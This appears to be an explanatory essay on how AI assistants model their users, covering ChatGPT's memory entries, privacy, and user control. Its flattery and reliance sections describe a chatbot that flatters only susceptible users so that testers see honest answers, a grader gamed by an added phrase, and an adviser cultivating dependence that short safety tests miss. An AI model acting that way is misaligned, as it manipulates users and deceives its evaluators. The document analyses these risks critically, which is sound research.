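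A model that assumes more about the user can have fewer parameters to estimate. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) studied a simulated robot car stuck behind trucks in the middle and right lanes. Its best move was to pull out in front of a driver in the left lane, who would then make room. One version of the robot assumed that the driver pursued a reward with five terms, such as making progress and keeping to the lane, and estimated their weights. Another used a neural network with more than 30,000 weights to predict the driver's movements without assuming any purpose behind them.

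The reward-based model needed the least data. Even with a lot of data, the neural network did not improve unless the data included examples of the robot driving nearly optimally. The reward-based model remained useful when the simulated driver violated the model's assumptions, and it also transferred better to new situations. Part of this was luck, because its wrong predictions happened to work well with the robot's short planning horizon. In an earlier version of the task, almost any prediction about the driver led to the right plan. An inaccurate user model can therefore still lead to good help, depending on the task.

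Results with real people are mixed. Estimating the user's goal helped in the Minecraft and *MindZero* studies. But Hui and Boutilier's adaptive help did no better than simpler methods, and neither did the vocabulary teacher that planned a week ahead.

The two successes used their models to choose the next few actions and kept updating those models. The failures relied on rewards that the designers had fixed in advance, or on a long chain of predictions about memory. This pattern is only plausible, because the four studies are small and differ in many other ways. None of them varied only the amount of detail in the user model, as a proper test of the premise would.

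### What ChatGPT writes down about its users

Privacy is a reason to model less even when the model is accurate. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the notes that ChatGPT's memory feature stored about real users. Eighty people requested their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it. The records of 65 of them contained 2,050 memory entries in total.

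Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of these entries (4%), and ChatGPT created the rest on its own initiative. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently.

About 52% of the entries contained psychological information. Of these, 73% recorded desires (including preferences and goals), 14% emotions and 11% beliefs. So ChatGPT's notes about people's minds are mostly about rewards, and a smaller share describes internal states, which go out of date faster.

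Personal data as the GDPR defines it also appeared in 28% of entries. Another GDPR category, which covers especially sensitive data such as health and religion, appeared in 7%. The language model that classified the entries agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on psychological categories but only 74% on the legal ones, so the figures for personal data are less certain.

OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) contained sensitive information, so even if all 84 requests had concerned such information, about 60 sensitive entries would have been stored without a request. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026), the study does not establish a breach of policy or law. Users could also review and delete their entries.

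Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the ChatGPT memories they studied as directly grounded in what users wrote. They based this figure on how many of an entry's words also appear somewhere in the user's history, which is a weak test of whether the entry is true. The history includes earlier memory entries, so one mistaken note can seem to support the next. A language model that judged the meaning rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend's party.

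### Flattery and reliance

A user model can let manipulation earn higher ratings than honesty when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose all users rate honest answers 0.70, but 5% rate flattery 0.90 and the rest rate it 0.60. A chatbot that can't tell users apart averages 0.70 by being honest and about 0.62 by flattering everyone, so training on ratings makes it honest. A chatbot that can recognise the susceptible users averages 0.71 by flattering only them, so training favours that instead, and testers who aren't susceptible would see only honest answers.

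*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that deployed assistants already agree with users too readily and that human preference data can reward this. An assistant can use stored notes, such as a note that a user distrusts a medicine, to better predict which answers the user would like to hear. Dash has warned that chatbots could reinforce people's existing beliefs, but the memory study did not test this, as Tech Times UK points out. *Remembered as Brief* did measure a related harm, in which a note about a user's anxiety led some models to leave out critical information.

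Better training signals might help. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that training on preference data may not reliably stop a model from taking decisions away from people if the data mostly capture immediate satisfaction, and it suggests rewarding empowerment explicitly. But empowerment is difficult to measure. A language model that graded answers sometimes treated identical advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added a phrase like "but you know best", so a chatbot could learn to add the phrase without changing anything else.

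An adviser can also gain from making people dependent on it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, $\varepsilon_t$:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

$\eta(m_t)$ is now the amount by which message $m_t$ builds reliance, and $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades. If a person initially follows the advice 10% of the time, reliance fades by 2% per round, and each message has $\eta = 0.1$, the person follows the advice 63% of the time after ten rounds. Oberman compares this with a driver who stops checking the directions because they are usually right and, a year later, can't find the way alone.

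An adviser that builds reliance loses some approval now and gains more later, so building reliance increases its total approval only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser that earns the most approval just answers questions when sessions last fifteen rounds, but cultivates reliance when they last sixteen. A safety test that uses short sessions could therefore miss the problem. Oberman's model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks another road.

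### Giving users control over the model

One remedy is to let users decide what the assistant can observe. Talebirad and colleagues propose that users turn each data source on or off, such as a calendar or a sleep tracker, and change their minds as they see how useful it is. Turning a source off has a price, which they express as

$$I(S_t; A_t) \le I(S_t; H_t).$$

An assistant's actions cannot reflect more information about the user's situation than its observations contain. If nothing it observes is related to whether the user wants tea or coffee today, a better language model won't help it choose. This limit is no reason to collect everything, since much of what a sleep tracker records is irrelevant to the choice of drink.

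Talebirad and colleagues call expanded access cooperative if the user controls it and benefits on reflection, and extractive if access or engagement grows without that benefit. In a field study they cite, people who told a chatbot more about their circumstances received more relevant suggestions, but some shared less because of inaccurate suggestions and privacy concerns.

The paper's own evidence comes from one author, who used a prototype called Organizm for six months. The prototype kept its notes in ordinary files that the author could read, edit and delete. The author added a calendar, deadlines and financial records for specific purposes, and corrected a budget that had left out a recurring expense. The number of daily logs fell from 24 in January to 9 in February, then rose to 30 or 31 in May and June. The author had helped design the system, and so was probably more patient with it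 than most users would be.

Users can correct an assistant's model of them only if they can see it and take the time to check it. ChatGPT's users can edit their entries, but when the system writes nearly all of them unasked, checking them becomes tedious. Errors can also spread from one assistant to another. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a Google tool that imports memories from other assistants, and argues that such a log contains less of what people said than of what a system inferred they meant. If the imported log records only that the user likes Nirvana, the new assistant cannot tell that the entry came from a request for similar bands.

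Deleting a note does not stop an assistant from making the same inference from the user's next message. Dash and colleagues therefore built a tool that rewrites messages before the chatbot sees them. It might turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. The researchers checked that the meaning stayed similar, but the answer could still be less helpful, because someone struggling to quit may need a different reply from someone writing an essay about quitting.

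Purpose limits let the assistant use a fact for one task but not for others. Talebirad and colleagues argue that permission to collect a signal should not cover every conclusion the assistant could draw from it. A user might share sleep data to plan the day without agreeing to inferences about their health. If the user withdraws permission, the system should also delete the summaries and backup copies that contain the data. OpenAI's rule about sensitive information is broadly this kind of limit. The entries that Dash and colleagues found suggest that a written rule needs checks on what the system stores.

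Limits on retention reduce what a leak can expose and remove outdated preferences. They also limit what the assistant can learn. An assistant that forgets everything after a week cannot learn that the user drinks decaffeinated coffee on Sundays. In Oberman's model, a short enough memory reset removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance, but it doesn't undo the effects of earlier advice. For example, a driver who has forgotten the way home will still need directions after the assistant deletes its records of the route.
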